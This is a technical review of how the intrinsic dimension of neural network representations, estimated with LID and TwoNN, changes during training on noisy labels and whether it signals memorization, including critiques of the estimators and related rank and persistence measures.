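# Intrinsic dimension during training as a signal that a network is memorizing noisy labels

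## Noisy labels, memorization and how the dimension of a representation is estimated

A neural network classifier learns from training examples, each with a class label. Large datasets usually contain some wrong labels, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". These errors are called label noise. Experimenters often create the noise themselves so that they know exactly which labels are wrong. A common method is symmetric noise, which replaces each label in a chosen share of the training examples with a different class picked uniformly at random.

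A large network that trains for long enough will fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. This is a case of memorization, which means fitting individual training examples in a way that does not carry over to unseen data. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled examples tends to rise while the network learns the real pattern and to drop once it starts fitting the wrong labels. People with a clean test set can watch for this drop and stop training in time, but those with only noisy data need a warning sign that does not depend on correct labels.

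Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed using intrinsic dimension as a signal that a network is memorizing noisy labels. Each layer of a network turns an input into a vector of activations, one number per unit, and this vector is the layer's representation of the input. The representations of many inputs form a cloud of points. These points may have hundreds of coordinates and still vary in only a few independent directions, and the number of those directions is the cloud's intrinsic dimension. Ma and colleagues found that an estimate of this number falls early in training on noisy labels and rises later, while the network fits the wrong labels.

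### Random labels and the order of learning

In the most extreme case of label noise, the labels have no relation to the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, created this case by giving a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image network, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network under the same settings scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception model fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The group retuned nothing for the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

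They also corrupted only part of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and test error rose steadily with the noise until it reached 90%, the level of guessing. At intermediate levels, then, a network captures what signal remains and fits the noise as well. (Noise rates do not transfer exactly between papers. Zhang and colleagues drew the replacement from all ten classes, the true one included, so a nominal 40% leaves 36% of labels wrong. Under the symmetric noise of Ma and colleagues, 40% means 40%.)

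The result was hard to explain with statistical learning theory, which had tied good performance on new data to limits on what a model can fit. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the problem, a network drawn from a simple class of models should have had high training error on random labels. Instead, training error was near zero. Regularization, meaning techniques that restrain a model during training, did not explain the difference either. Most of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested could fit random labels with regularizers on, though AlexNet, an older image network, could not under weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

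Networks can memorize everything, but that doesn't establish whether they do so on real data, or in what order. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise. In one experiment they trained a small network for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, from 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. With real images and random labels, the differences were slightly larger than chance would produce, a sign that the network was still using some shared pattern. This suggests that easy examples are easy because they fit patterns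 that many examples share and that a network finds within one epoch.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the learned function was. Their critical sample ratio is the share of data points that have another point within a small fixed distance that the network assigns to a different class. A high ratio means that class boundaries run close to many data points. Networks trained on noise had a much higher ratio than networks trained on real data. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. For partly noisy datasets, the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites high validation accuracy early in training as the main evidence, and proposes a mechanism. Each training step follows the average of the corrections (gradients) computed from individual examples. Correctly labelled examples of a class produce similar corrections, which add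 up, while mislabelled ones produce inconsistent corrections that largely cancel.

This explanation only makes the order plausible. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that the 2017 observation came without a rigorous explanation. More is known about deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. They learn the strongest correlations between input and output first, so they learn the noisy ones late.

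In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small convolutional networks on the same randomly labelled copy of CIFAR-10, each from different starting weights. All of them ended with nearly identical predictions on the training images, but their predictions on unseen images diverged as each network grew more confident. Networks trained on the true labels showed little disagreement on either set. A memorizing network's predictions outside the training images therefore depend on its starting weights.

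Attri and Guth also studied how memorization depends on the amount of data. For random labels, a fitted curve puts the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy at about 34.7 plus a term inversely proportional to dataset size, or about 59 epochs for a sixteenth of CIFAR-10 and 36 for all of it. Arpit and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with noisy datasets taking substantially more epochs as they grew. Their 2017 experiment used fully connected networks of fixed width and replaced some of the images with noise, whereas the 2026 curve comes from wide convolutional networks. For random-pixel images, the advantage of larger datasets disappeared when Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data. Memorization time therefore depends on the training recipe, which is a reason to look for the onset of memorization in the network itself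 rather than at a fixed epoch.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Dimension governs how quickly room grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The volume of a $D$-dimensional ball grows as $r^D$, so two measurements are enough to recover $D$:

$$D = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

A finite set of data points has no volume, so we can count the points inside a ball instead. If 10 points lie within distance 1 of a point $x$ and 40 lie within distance 2, the dimension around $x$ is $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$, regardless of how many coordinates the surrounding space has.

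Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, makes this exact by replacing the count with a probability. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. Ma and colleagues take over a definition by the computer scientist Michael Houle, one of their co-authors:

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

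The LID at $x$ is the limit of this quantity as $r$ goes to zero. It is the percentage by which the enclosed probability grows when the radius grows by one per cent. If the data near $x$ fill a $D$-dimensional surface evenly, then $F(r) = c\,r^D$ for some constant $c$, and the LID is exactly $D$. Otherwise, it roughly indicates the dimension of the surface that would best fit the data around $x$, and it need not be a whole number.

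In practice nobody knows $F$, and one has to estimate the LID from the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the derivation of the standard method, which goes back to Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel in 2004. Take the distance to the $k$-th neighbour as the radius of the ball and divide the $k-1$ smaller distances by it. If the points fill $d$ dimensions evenly, each of these ratios $u$ behaves like an independent draw with density $d\,u^{d-1}$ between 0 and 1. The log-likelihood of the observed ratios is $(k-1)\ln d + (d-1)\sum \ln u_i$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $d = -(k-1)/\sum \ln u_i$, the maximum-likelihood estimate. Ma and colleagues use a version that divides by $k$ where Levina and Bickel divide by $k-1$:

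$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_{\max}(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour and $r_{\max}(x)$ the largest of these distances.

For example, suppose a point has four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Dividing each distance by the largest, 1, leaves it unchanged. The logarithms of these ratios are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, which sum to −2.367 and have a mean of −0.592. The estimated dimension is the negative inverse of this mean, about 1.69.

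Neighbours along a line are expected to be evenly spaced, and the correct estimate there is 1. The estimate is too high because it uses only four neighbours. With 20 evenly spaced neighbours the same formula gives 1.14, and with 100 it gives 1.03. Dividing by $k-1$ lowers the four-neighbour value to 1.27. Two clouds can still be compared despite this bias. On a flat sheet, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows as $r^2$, so the four neighbours would be at about 0.5, 0.71, 0.87 and 1. The estimate is then 3.4, exactly double the value for the line.

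The formula uses only the ratios of distances, so if a network doubles all its activations, every distance doubles and the estimate doesn't change. But adding the same amount to every distance has a large effect. Moving the four neighbours out to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 raises the estimate from 1.7 to 4.5, because the neighbours are now at nearly equal distances.

### Estimation within random batches

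Finding a point's true nearest neighbours requires measuring its distance to every other training example, and doing this for many points after every epoch would take a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues instead search for neighbours inside small random batches. After each epoch they draw ten batches of 128 training examples and record the output of the network's second-to-last layer for each example. They then find each example's 20 nearest neighbours among the other 127 in its batch and apply the formula. The mean of the 1,280 estimates is the LID score for that epoch. The calculation adds about 1 to 2% to the training time and does not use the labels.

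LID is defined for an infinitely small ball, and the proof that the estimate converges to the right value, as Schulte and Rügamer present it, requires a large sample, many neighbours and a neighbourhood that is a vanishing fraction of the sample. The shortcut doesn't meet these conditions, since 20 neighbours out of 127 are 16% of the batch. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 128 contains about 13 examples of each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of an image must usually include several from other classes. The score therefore depends on both the shape of the cloud within a class and the positions of the classes relative to each other.

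A larger $k$ widens the ball and a larger sample shrinks it, so the absolute value of the score depends on both choices. Sample size has less effect in higher dimensions, because the typical distance between neighbouring points shrinks only as $P^{-1/d}$ for $P$ points in $d$ dimensions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation to explain why high-dimensional data are hard to sample. Going from a batch of 128 to all 50,000 images brings neighbours about 20 times closer if the cloud is two-dimensional, but only 1.35 times closer if it has 20 dimensions. In the 20-dimensional case, the ball stays almost as wide as the cloud and extends past its edges, where there are no more points to count, so the estimate comes out low.

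A LID score of 8 means little without the layer, the batch size and $k$, and scores from different papers are comparable only if all three match. Ma and colleagues varied $k$ and the number of batches on CIFAR-10 at several noise rates and found that their training scheme was relatively insensitive to both. They were testing how well the scheme performs, so this result does not show that the score itself is independent of $k$.

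### The TwoNN estimator

Many studies of neural representations use a different estimator, TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017. It uses only the ratio $\rho$ of each point's distance to its second nearest neighbour to its distance to the first. If the points lie evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface at that small scale, the probability that $\rho$ exceeds a value $t$ is $t^{-d}$, and the mean of $\ln \rho$ is $1/d$. On a flat sheet this mean is 0.5, which corresponds to a second neighbour about 1.65 times as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is 0.1, a ratio of about 1.1. TwoNN averages the logarithms over all points and inverts the result, or equivalently, for large samples, fits a straight line through the origin whose slope is $d$. One ratio is far too noisy to estimate the dimension at a single point, so TwoNN returns one dimension for the whole cloud, whereas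 LID gives one for each point. Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN is the maximum-likelihood method with $k = 2$, pooled over the sample, and that both estimate the same quantity. TwoNN uses the smallest neighbourhood that the sample allows, so it can return a different value from an estimate with $k = 20$ on the same cloud.

### Rank, and the dimension of a training problem

Two other quantities have similar names. The first is the rank, or linear dimension, of the activations: the number of straight-line directions needed to contain the cloud. A helix shows the difference. It is a curve, so one number locates any point on it and its intrinsic dimension is 1, but no flat plane contains it and its rank is 3. Activations almost always vary at least slightly in a great many directions, so researchers tend to replace the strict rank with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the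 directions, such as the entropy of the eigenvalues. A few dominant directions give a low value. (The class-manifold dimension used in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* is different again: it is the effective dimension of the cloud formed by all examples that share a label, measured by how it affects linear separation.)

The second concerns the network's parameters, not its activations. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) measured how many directions in parameter space a network needs to learn a task. They fixed the starting weights at random, drew a random $d$-dimensional slice through the space of all weights, and allowed training to move only within the slice. They then increased $d$ until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one, and took that $d$ as the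 intrinsic dimension. In a toy problem where 1,000 parameters have to satisfy 10 separate sums, the intrinsic dimension is 10, since the other 990 directions are free. For a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it was about 750.

Li and colleagues ran the same measurement on MNIST with shuffled labels, using training accuracy because test accuracy stays at chance. Memorizing 50,000 random labels took about 190,000 directions, or 3.8 per label. Smaller sets took more directions per label, which is consistent with Attri and Guth's later finding that random labels need fewer epochs when there are more of them. Memorization is demanding by this measure too, but the measure describes a task and an architecture as a whole and requires many separate training runs, so it can't be computed at a given epoch of a single run. Li and colleagues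 also distinguish it from the intrinsic dimension of a dataset.

### Whether the estimates track the true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer published the most serious challenge to these estimators in April 2026. Their first objection is bias. On artificial surfaces of known dimension, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the gap grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Researchers already knew about the underestimation and usually responded by treating the estimate as a lower bound and trusting comparisons between layers, which works only if the bias is consistent.

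Their second objection is a proof that it is not. Nearly all the building blocks of neural networks are Lipschitz maps: there is a constant $L$ such that two outputs are never more than $L$ times as far apart as the two inputs were. Take a small ball of radius $r$ around an input. The layer sends everything in it into a ball of radius $Lr$ around the output, so the second ball holds at least as much probability as the first. The constant $L$ makes no difference to the rate of growth as $r$ shrinks to zero, and it follows that the dimension at the output cannot exceed the dimension at the input. A layer can flatten the cloud, or fold it, but cannot add an independent direction. The true dimension can therefore only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. (Standard self-attention, the central operation of language models, meets the condition only for bounded inputs.)

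In almost every study that Schulte and Rügamer review, the estimated dimension rises through the early layers before it falls. They reproduced the rise in image networks, including for single classes of images, and in three open language models. The true dimension cannot have risen, so the estimates were not tracking it, even loosely.

The estimates did follow a change in the distances between neighbours. In the early layers of the language models, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, so the ratios between their distances shrank towards one and the estimate went up, as in the hand-worked case where 1.7 became 4.5. The pattern of estimates across layers also closely matched the entropy of the eigenvalues. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how variance is distributed over linear directions. Intrinsic dimension is defined differently from linear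 spread, but the usual estimators may in practice respond largely to linear spread. The evidence for that link is a resemblance between curves, and Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal account to future work.

The theorem compares successive layers of one network, so it does not apply to a LID curve over training, which compares the same layer at successive epochs. The network at epoch 60 computes its representations from the original images, not from the representations at epoch 20. The true dimension at a layer may therefore rise between the two epochs, as long as it stays below that of the images. A rising LID score late in training is consistent with Schulte and Rügamer's theorem. However, their result means that the rise alone is not grounds for concluding that the true dimension increased, because estimators of the same family have risen in a setting where the true dimension could not.

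An estimate of intrinsic dimension can signal when to stop or change training even if it doesn't equal the true dimension. It has to change direction at about the same epoch as test accuracy, across datasets and noise levels, and only experiments with known true labels can establish that. The estimator's bias matters less if the layer, $k$ and the batch size stay the same throughout training, but it doesn't cancel out completely because its size depends on the shape of the point cloud, which changes during training.

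Stretching is the clearest example. Cagnetta and colleagues note that multiplying one coordinate of a cloud by a large factor elongates the cloud so much that its measured dimension is one, whatever its true dimension. If a later layer undoes the stretch, the measured dimension rises again, although no directions of variation have been added. The effect depends on the sample size. If 128 points are scattered over a flat strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide, the 20 nearest neighbours of a point reach about 8 units in each direction along the strip, and the strip looks like a line. With 50,000 points, the 20 nearest neighbours fit in a circle of radius 0.11, and the strip looks two-dimensional. A LID score from batches of 128 can therefore fall when training lengthens one axis of the cloud and rise when training shortens it, even if the representations still vary in the same number of directions.

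## How dimension changes during training with clean and with corrupted labels

Ma and colleagues trained a 5-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a 12-layer one on CIFAR-10, each separately with correct labels and with 40% symmetric label noise. They plotted the LID score, averaged over 1,280 test images, alongside training and test accuracy throughout training.

With the correct labels, the score fell while test accuracy rose, until the score levelled off at its lowest and accuracy at its highest. With noisy labels, the score also fell at first, though not as far, and then rose steadily, while test accuracy rose and then dropped. Ma and colleagues call the two stages compression and expansion, and the epoch between them the turning point. They report similar trends, without showing the curves, for a 6-layer convolutional network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and for a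 44-layer residual network (a deep design with shortcuts between layers) on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

In later experiments by Ma and colleagues, standard training on 40% noisy labels gave an average test accuracy of 68.5% on MNIST and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, against 99.2% and 89.3% with the correct labels. The change in dimension is harder to quantify because they published the LID scores only as plotted curves, and their text gives neither the lowest score nor the epoch of the turning point. The plots support the claim that the score and test accuracy change direction in the same part of training, but they do not establish how many epochs separate the two changes or whether that gap is consistent across runs.

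Measuring the score on test images affects what a rise means, because the network never trains on these images and so has no wrong labels to fit for them. If their score rises, fitting the wrong labels of some training images must have changed how the network arranges images in general. Ma and colleagues use training images instead in their training scheme, D2L.

### The turning point and the learning rate

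The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Ma and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten after epochs 40 and 80 of 120 on CIFAR-10, after epochs 20 and 40 of 50 on MNIST and SVHN, and after epochs 80, 120 and 160 of 200 on CIFAR-100. They give this schedule for their comparison of training methods and mention no other for the first curves. In that comparison, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under D2L settled at around epoch 60, about 20 epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, while the other methods went on to lose a substantial part of their accuracy.

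A cut in the learning rate could change both the score and test accuracy. Large steps can undo what a network has just learned about a single example, so memorization may start only once the steps become small. The score and test accuracy would then turn at about the same epoch because of the schedule. The cut might also affect the geometry directly. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked how evenly the weight matrices of an image network spread their effect over different directions. Each tenfold cut in the learning rate changed this measure sharply, although all the labels were correct.

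The runs with correct labels are a partial control. If they followed the same learning-rate schedule, the cuts alone did not make the score rise, and the wrong labels were also necessary. But the runs with correct labels have no turning point, so the published curves cannot show whether the onset of memorization or the schedule determines when it occurs in the noisy runs. Testing this would require moving the cut to a different epoch to see whether the turning point moves with it, or training at a constant learning rate.

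### A second set of curves

In *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019), Luo, Zhu and Pfister proposed an extra training penalty that does not use the labels. The network processes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example with different crops, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions. To show that the penalty prevents memorization, they trained on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform label noise and plotted the LID score at the second-to-last layer, averaged over 1,280 test images, following the 2018 setup.

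Luo and colleagues compared their penalty with two older methods. Bootstrap-hard trains on a mixture of the given label and the class the network predicts, and forward correction adjusts the predictions using an estimate of how often each class receives each wrong label. The LID score fell and then rose under both older methods, and it ended lowest of all the methods under the new penalty. Luo and colleagues took this as support for their claim that the penalty improves generalization, since they assumed that a lower LID score generally indicates better generalization.

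The plot by Luo and colleagues agrees with the 2018 result at a higher noise rate, but it is weak as a replication. It uses the same dataset and setup, possibly including the same cuts in the learning rate, and Ma and colleagues had already plotted both older methods at 60% noise. The error rates that Luo and colleagues list for those methods at 60% noise, 29.43% and 27.59%, match the 2018 accuracies to the second decimal, so they appear to have taken them from the 2018 paper. They do not state whether they retrained the two methods for the LID plot. They also tested asymmetric noise, in which trucks are labeled as automobiles and cats and dogs swap labels, but they plotted the LID score only for uniform noise.

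A lower LID score does not always mean better generalization. In the 2018 data, at 60% noise on CIFAR-10, a method called backward correction had both a low LID score and a low test accuracy, about 45%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. A low score can therefore come from a network that has learned the real pattern or from one that has learned very little, so one also has to check the accuracy to tell which.

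### Other networks and human labelling errors

In their conference slides, Ma and colleagues listed other kinds of noise and other network architectures as future work. The closest recent test is in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026). For each point, they took ten neighbours and measured how many straight-line directions contribute to the variation among them. This gives a local dimension, though not by the LID estimator.

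On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, this dimension was higher when more labels were wrong. The runs had none, a quarter or half of the training images selected for a random new label, with five runs at each level. The correlation between noise level and dimension was 0.946 at both epoch 25 and epoch 50. If this is a rank correlation, as others in the paper are, it is about as high as three groups of five runs allow, so the runs with more noise nearly always had the higher dimension. This agrees with the 2018 finding that noisy training never reaches the low score of clean training. But the result comes from two epochs, so it can't show whether dimension fell and then rose during training.

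Sun and colleagues instead tracked total persistence during training. If we connect every pair of points closer together than some threshold and gradually raise the threshold, loops form and later fill in. Total persistence adds up how long the loops last. It describes the cloud's shape rather than its dimension, but it is also computed from the second-to-last layer without using the labels.

At epoch 10 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, runs with more noise had lower persistence (correlation −0.969), but by epoch 50 the correlation had weakened to −0.225. When half of the images were selected for relabelling, the noisy runs started below the clean ones and later rose above them. The table gives the first epoch from which every noisy run stayed above its clean counterpart. The columns use different ways of computing distances because a network can increase the raw distances just by making all its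 activations larger.

| Network and dataset | Raw distances | Angles only | Activations rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 30 | 30 | never |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | never | never | never |

The crossover appeared at epoch 20 or 30 in one setting, depended on the measure in another and was absent in the third. It was also absent on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, however the distances were computed, and in a deeper residual network on CIFAR-10, as Sun and colleagues had predicted from the clean run. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average persistence of the clean runs rose over 100 epochs and stayed above that of the noisy runs. In a small vision transformer, an image network built on attention instead of convolution, the correlation between noise and persistence was −0.962 at both epoch 10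 and epoch 50, so there was no sign that the noisy runs were catching up with the clean ones. In DistilBERT, a compact language model trained to classify news articles, persistence at epoch 10 was higher with more noise, the opposite of the image results.

These failures don't directly contradict the LID curves, because loops and dimension are different properties. The CIFAR-100 runs may also have been too short. Ma and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on that dataset and first cut the learning rate after epoch 80, while Sun and colleagues' persistence figures for it compare epochs 10 and 50. Still, the results from Sun and colleagues suggest that a geometric signal found on CIFAR-10 may not appear on other data or in other networks.

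Sun and colleagues also compared correctly labelled and mislabelled training images within one network. They used a fixed set of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and computed persistence separately for the two groups, using 300 points from each. They found no difference at epoch 10, but by epoch 50 the mislabelled images had higher persistence in all eight runs at each noise level. The factor was 1.29 when a quarter of the images were selected for relabelling and 1.37 when half were.

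At that point the network assigned only 7 to 11% of the mislabelled images to their wrong class and still assigned 71 to 79% to their original class. The representations of these images had therefore changed before the network fitted most of the wrong labels. If LID behaves the same way, a rising score would be an early warning, and expansion would begin before the network had memorized most of the noise.

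For each group, Sun and colleagues also generated artificial clouds with the same spread as the real classes in every direction, but no other structure. The real clouds had higher persistence than the artificial ones, but the size of this gap did not differ detectably between the two groups. Differences in spread may therefore be enough to explain the contrast between the groups. Schulte and Rügamer raised the same possibility for estimates of intrinsic dimension.

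Human labeling errors are less random than symmetric noise, because annotators tend to confuse classes that look alike. Sun and colleagues and *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) both ran tests on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by people. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.936 between the share of wrong labels and persistence when they scaled every activation vector to the same length, but only 0.302 when they used raw distances. The signal therefore also exists under human errors, but the size of the activations can hide it.

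Bathula and Joshi measured the effective rank of the last-layer gradients from individual training examples, a measure of how many directions the gradients spread over. Each gradient is the product of the example's representation and its error, the difference between the predicted class probabilities and the given label. In a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric label noise, the effective rank rose until epoch 40 and then fell. The average peak grew from 28.9 with correct labels to 97.1 at 60% noise. They saw the same rise and fall on CIFAR-100, in vision transformers, and with the human labeling errors in CIFAR-10N.

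The effective rank of the gradients falls late in training while the LID score rises, and the labels may explain the difference. Random wrong labels make the errors point toward many different classes, which spreads the gradients over more directions even if the representations stay the same. Once the network has fitted the wrong labels, most of those errors are gone. The effective rank is therefore good evidence about when memorization happens, but weak evidence about the dimension of the representations.

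Bathula and Joshi also timed the rise in rank, defining its onset as the first epoch at which the rank had made 20% of its total increase. In several settings, the onset came before the drop in test accuracy. The total increase is known only once the run is complete, so they describe this lead as a comparison after the fact and not as a prediction rule. In the vision transformers, the lead depended on the thresholds they chose.

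### Weight matrices under random labels

In a chapter based on a 2024 paper, Yunis repeated the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues and examined the weights instead of the activations. He trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (VGG) and a recurrent network (LSTM), each with true labels and with random ones. He kept the learning rate constant because Zhang and colleagues had lowered it to zero, and random labels take until late in training to fit. This avoids the confound in the 2018 curves.

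A weight matrix turns the output of one layer into the input of the next. One can break any matrix down into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, with a stretch factor for each pair, called a singular value. Yunis divides the singular values by their sum to get shares $p_i$ and defines the effective rank as their entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four singular values are equal, this is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If one of them makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. (Bathula and Joshi apply the exponential function to their entropy, which turns 1.39 back into 4.)

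The fully connected network reached zero training error with both kinds of labels. Its inner layers had a low effective rank when trained on true labels and a much higher one when trained on random labels. Yunis suggests that examples of a true class share structure, which shows up in the weights, while randomly labelled examples share no such structure.

He also measured the alignment between neighbouring layers. Let $u_i$ be the output direction with the $i$-th largest singular value in one layer and $v'_i$ the corresponding input direction in the next. The alignment is the absolute value of their inner product, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. When it is high, the second layer responds most strongly to what the first layer amplifies most. With true labels, alignment developed between the middle layers and lasted until the end of training, but with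 random labels it appeared and then vanished. VGG and the LSTM showed similar results with weaker alignment, and the LSTM did not fit the random labels completely.

The rise and fall in alignment resembles the two stages in the LID curves, but alignment is measured on weights and LID on representations. The dimension of a representation depends on the data as well as the weights. A matrix with equal singular values has the highest possible effective rank, yet if its inputs all lie on a line, so do its outputs. A matrix that stretches one direction far more than the others has a very low effective rank, but it leaves the true dimension of its inputs unchanged. Ma and colleagues also left 60% of the labels correct, and their networks learned a real pattern before test accuracy dropped. The alignment measurements used entirely random labels, so there is no peak in test accuracy to compare with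 the change in alignment.

### Correlation and cause

In the LID plots, the LID score starts to rise in the same part of training where accuracy starts to fall. This rise in dimension, or expansion, may cause the drop in accuracy, and Ma and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they call expansion a key factor behind poor generalization. Alternatively, fitting the wrong labels may cause both, by making the predictions worse and by rearranging the representations in a way that raises the score. The curves would look the same under either explanation.

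Experiments that change the training method have not settled whether the rise in dimension itself hurts test accuracy. D2L and the penalty of Luo and colleagues both lead to a lower dimension score and higher test accuracy, but they also reduce how much the network fits the wrong labels. A cleaner experiment would hold the dimension down while still letting the network fit every wrong label. The dimension itself would matter if test accuracy still improved, whereas the usual drop in accuracy would mean that the rise in the score is a by-product of memorization.

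A dimension curve may reflect another quantity that changes at the same time. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, had this problem with statistical complexity, which they computed from a network's predictions, not its representations. This measure is zero when the network assigns all probability to one class or equal probability to every class, and it is higher in between. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST. At noise rates up to 40%, average complexity peaked before memorization began. At higher rates it peaked during memorization, close to the epoch at which the network's average confidence reached about 0.6. Baygorrea and Gomes could not tell from these runs whether the peak followed memorization or confidence.

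The pattern under uniform noise was similar with a smoothly decreasing learning rate. But under pair-flip noise, which always replaces a label with the next class in the list, the peak came within the first two epochs. A statistic computed without labels can thus reach its turning point before memorization at one noise rate, during memorization at another, and much earlier with a different type of noise. The 2018 and 2019 LID curves cover only symmetric or uniform noise, so they don't show whether the turning point of the LID score shifts in the same way.

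A rise in the score could be a useful warning even if it were only a by-product of memorization. But the published LID curves are too few to show how closely the turning point tracks the peak of test accuracy under other learning-rate schedules or with human labelling errors.

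## Where in the network memorization changes dimension

The LID curves all come from the second-to-last layer. If memorization mostly changes other layers, a score computed from this one could miss it or detect it late. Several studies that compare layers within one network seem at first to disagree on whether memorization raises or lowers dimension.

### Dimension from layer to layer

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) used TwoNN to estimate dimension across the layers of 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. Within single classes, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked at 100 to 120 in every network except AlexNet, then fell toward the output. When they pooled images of all classes, the dimension of the second-to-last layer ranged from about 12 in a 152-layer residual network to about 25 in AlexNet.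 Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer mistakes on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error.

That correlation compares different architectures. Ansuini and colleagues also trained one architecture, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 from 50 starting points, and found no correlation between dimension and accuracy (−0.003). They attribute this to how little the accuracy varied between runs. A lower dimension therefore doesn't identify the more accurate of two similar runs.

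Ansuini and colleagues then compared true and shuffled labels on MNIST, using a small network with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer of ten. The images had an estimated dimension of about 13. With true labels, the estimate fell from layer to layer. With shuffled labels, the network reached zero training error, but the estimate grew considerably in the second half of the network and almost reached 10 at the output, the maximum for ten units. The paper plots the values for the other layers but doesn't list them. Ansuini and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Ma and colleagues, that fitting noisy labels increases dimension, and they suggest using a rise across the final layers to recognize a network trained on inconsistent labels.

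Schulte and Rügamer's theorem implies that the true dimension cannot grow from one layer to the next, so the growth measured across the second half of the random-label network must come from how the estimator responds to distances. The theorem does not cover the difference between the two networks at the same layer, so that difference may be real.

Ansuini and colleagues deliberately produced a similar rise by adding a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same amount for every pixel. This stretched the cloud of images along one direction and lowered their estimated dimension from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, but the estimated dimension now rose in its first layers before falling. The added brightness doesn't help identify the digit, so the early layers probably removed it, which undid the stretch. Ansuini and colleagues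 offer this as an explanation for the early rise in large networks, but did not test whether something similar causes the late rise under random labels.

Their results also show a limit to Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that these estimators mostly reflect linear spread. In the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, about 200 linear directions covered 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. For an artificial Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations, TwoNN gave a far higher value, which kept growing as they added points. Both sets of points had the same linear spread, so TwoNN must also respond to something else, such as curvature.

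The most direct challenge to the 2018 result comes from a VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. They measured dimension several times per epoch over roughly the first seven epochs. In the second-to-last layer it dropped sharply and then slowly rose, while test accuracy showed no substantial sign of overfitting. Someone watching this run for a turning point would therefore have had a false alarm. A cut in the learning rate cannot explain the rise, because the rate was not due to change until epoch 100. In the 2018 curves for correct labels, by contrast, the score fell and levelled off. Ansuini and colleagues used a different estimator and measured more often than Ma and colleagues, and either difference could matter. They conclude that dimension in this layer is not always a reliable sign of overfitting and that its reliability may depend on the architecture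 and the data.

### Separating examples by their true and random labels

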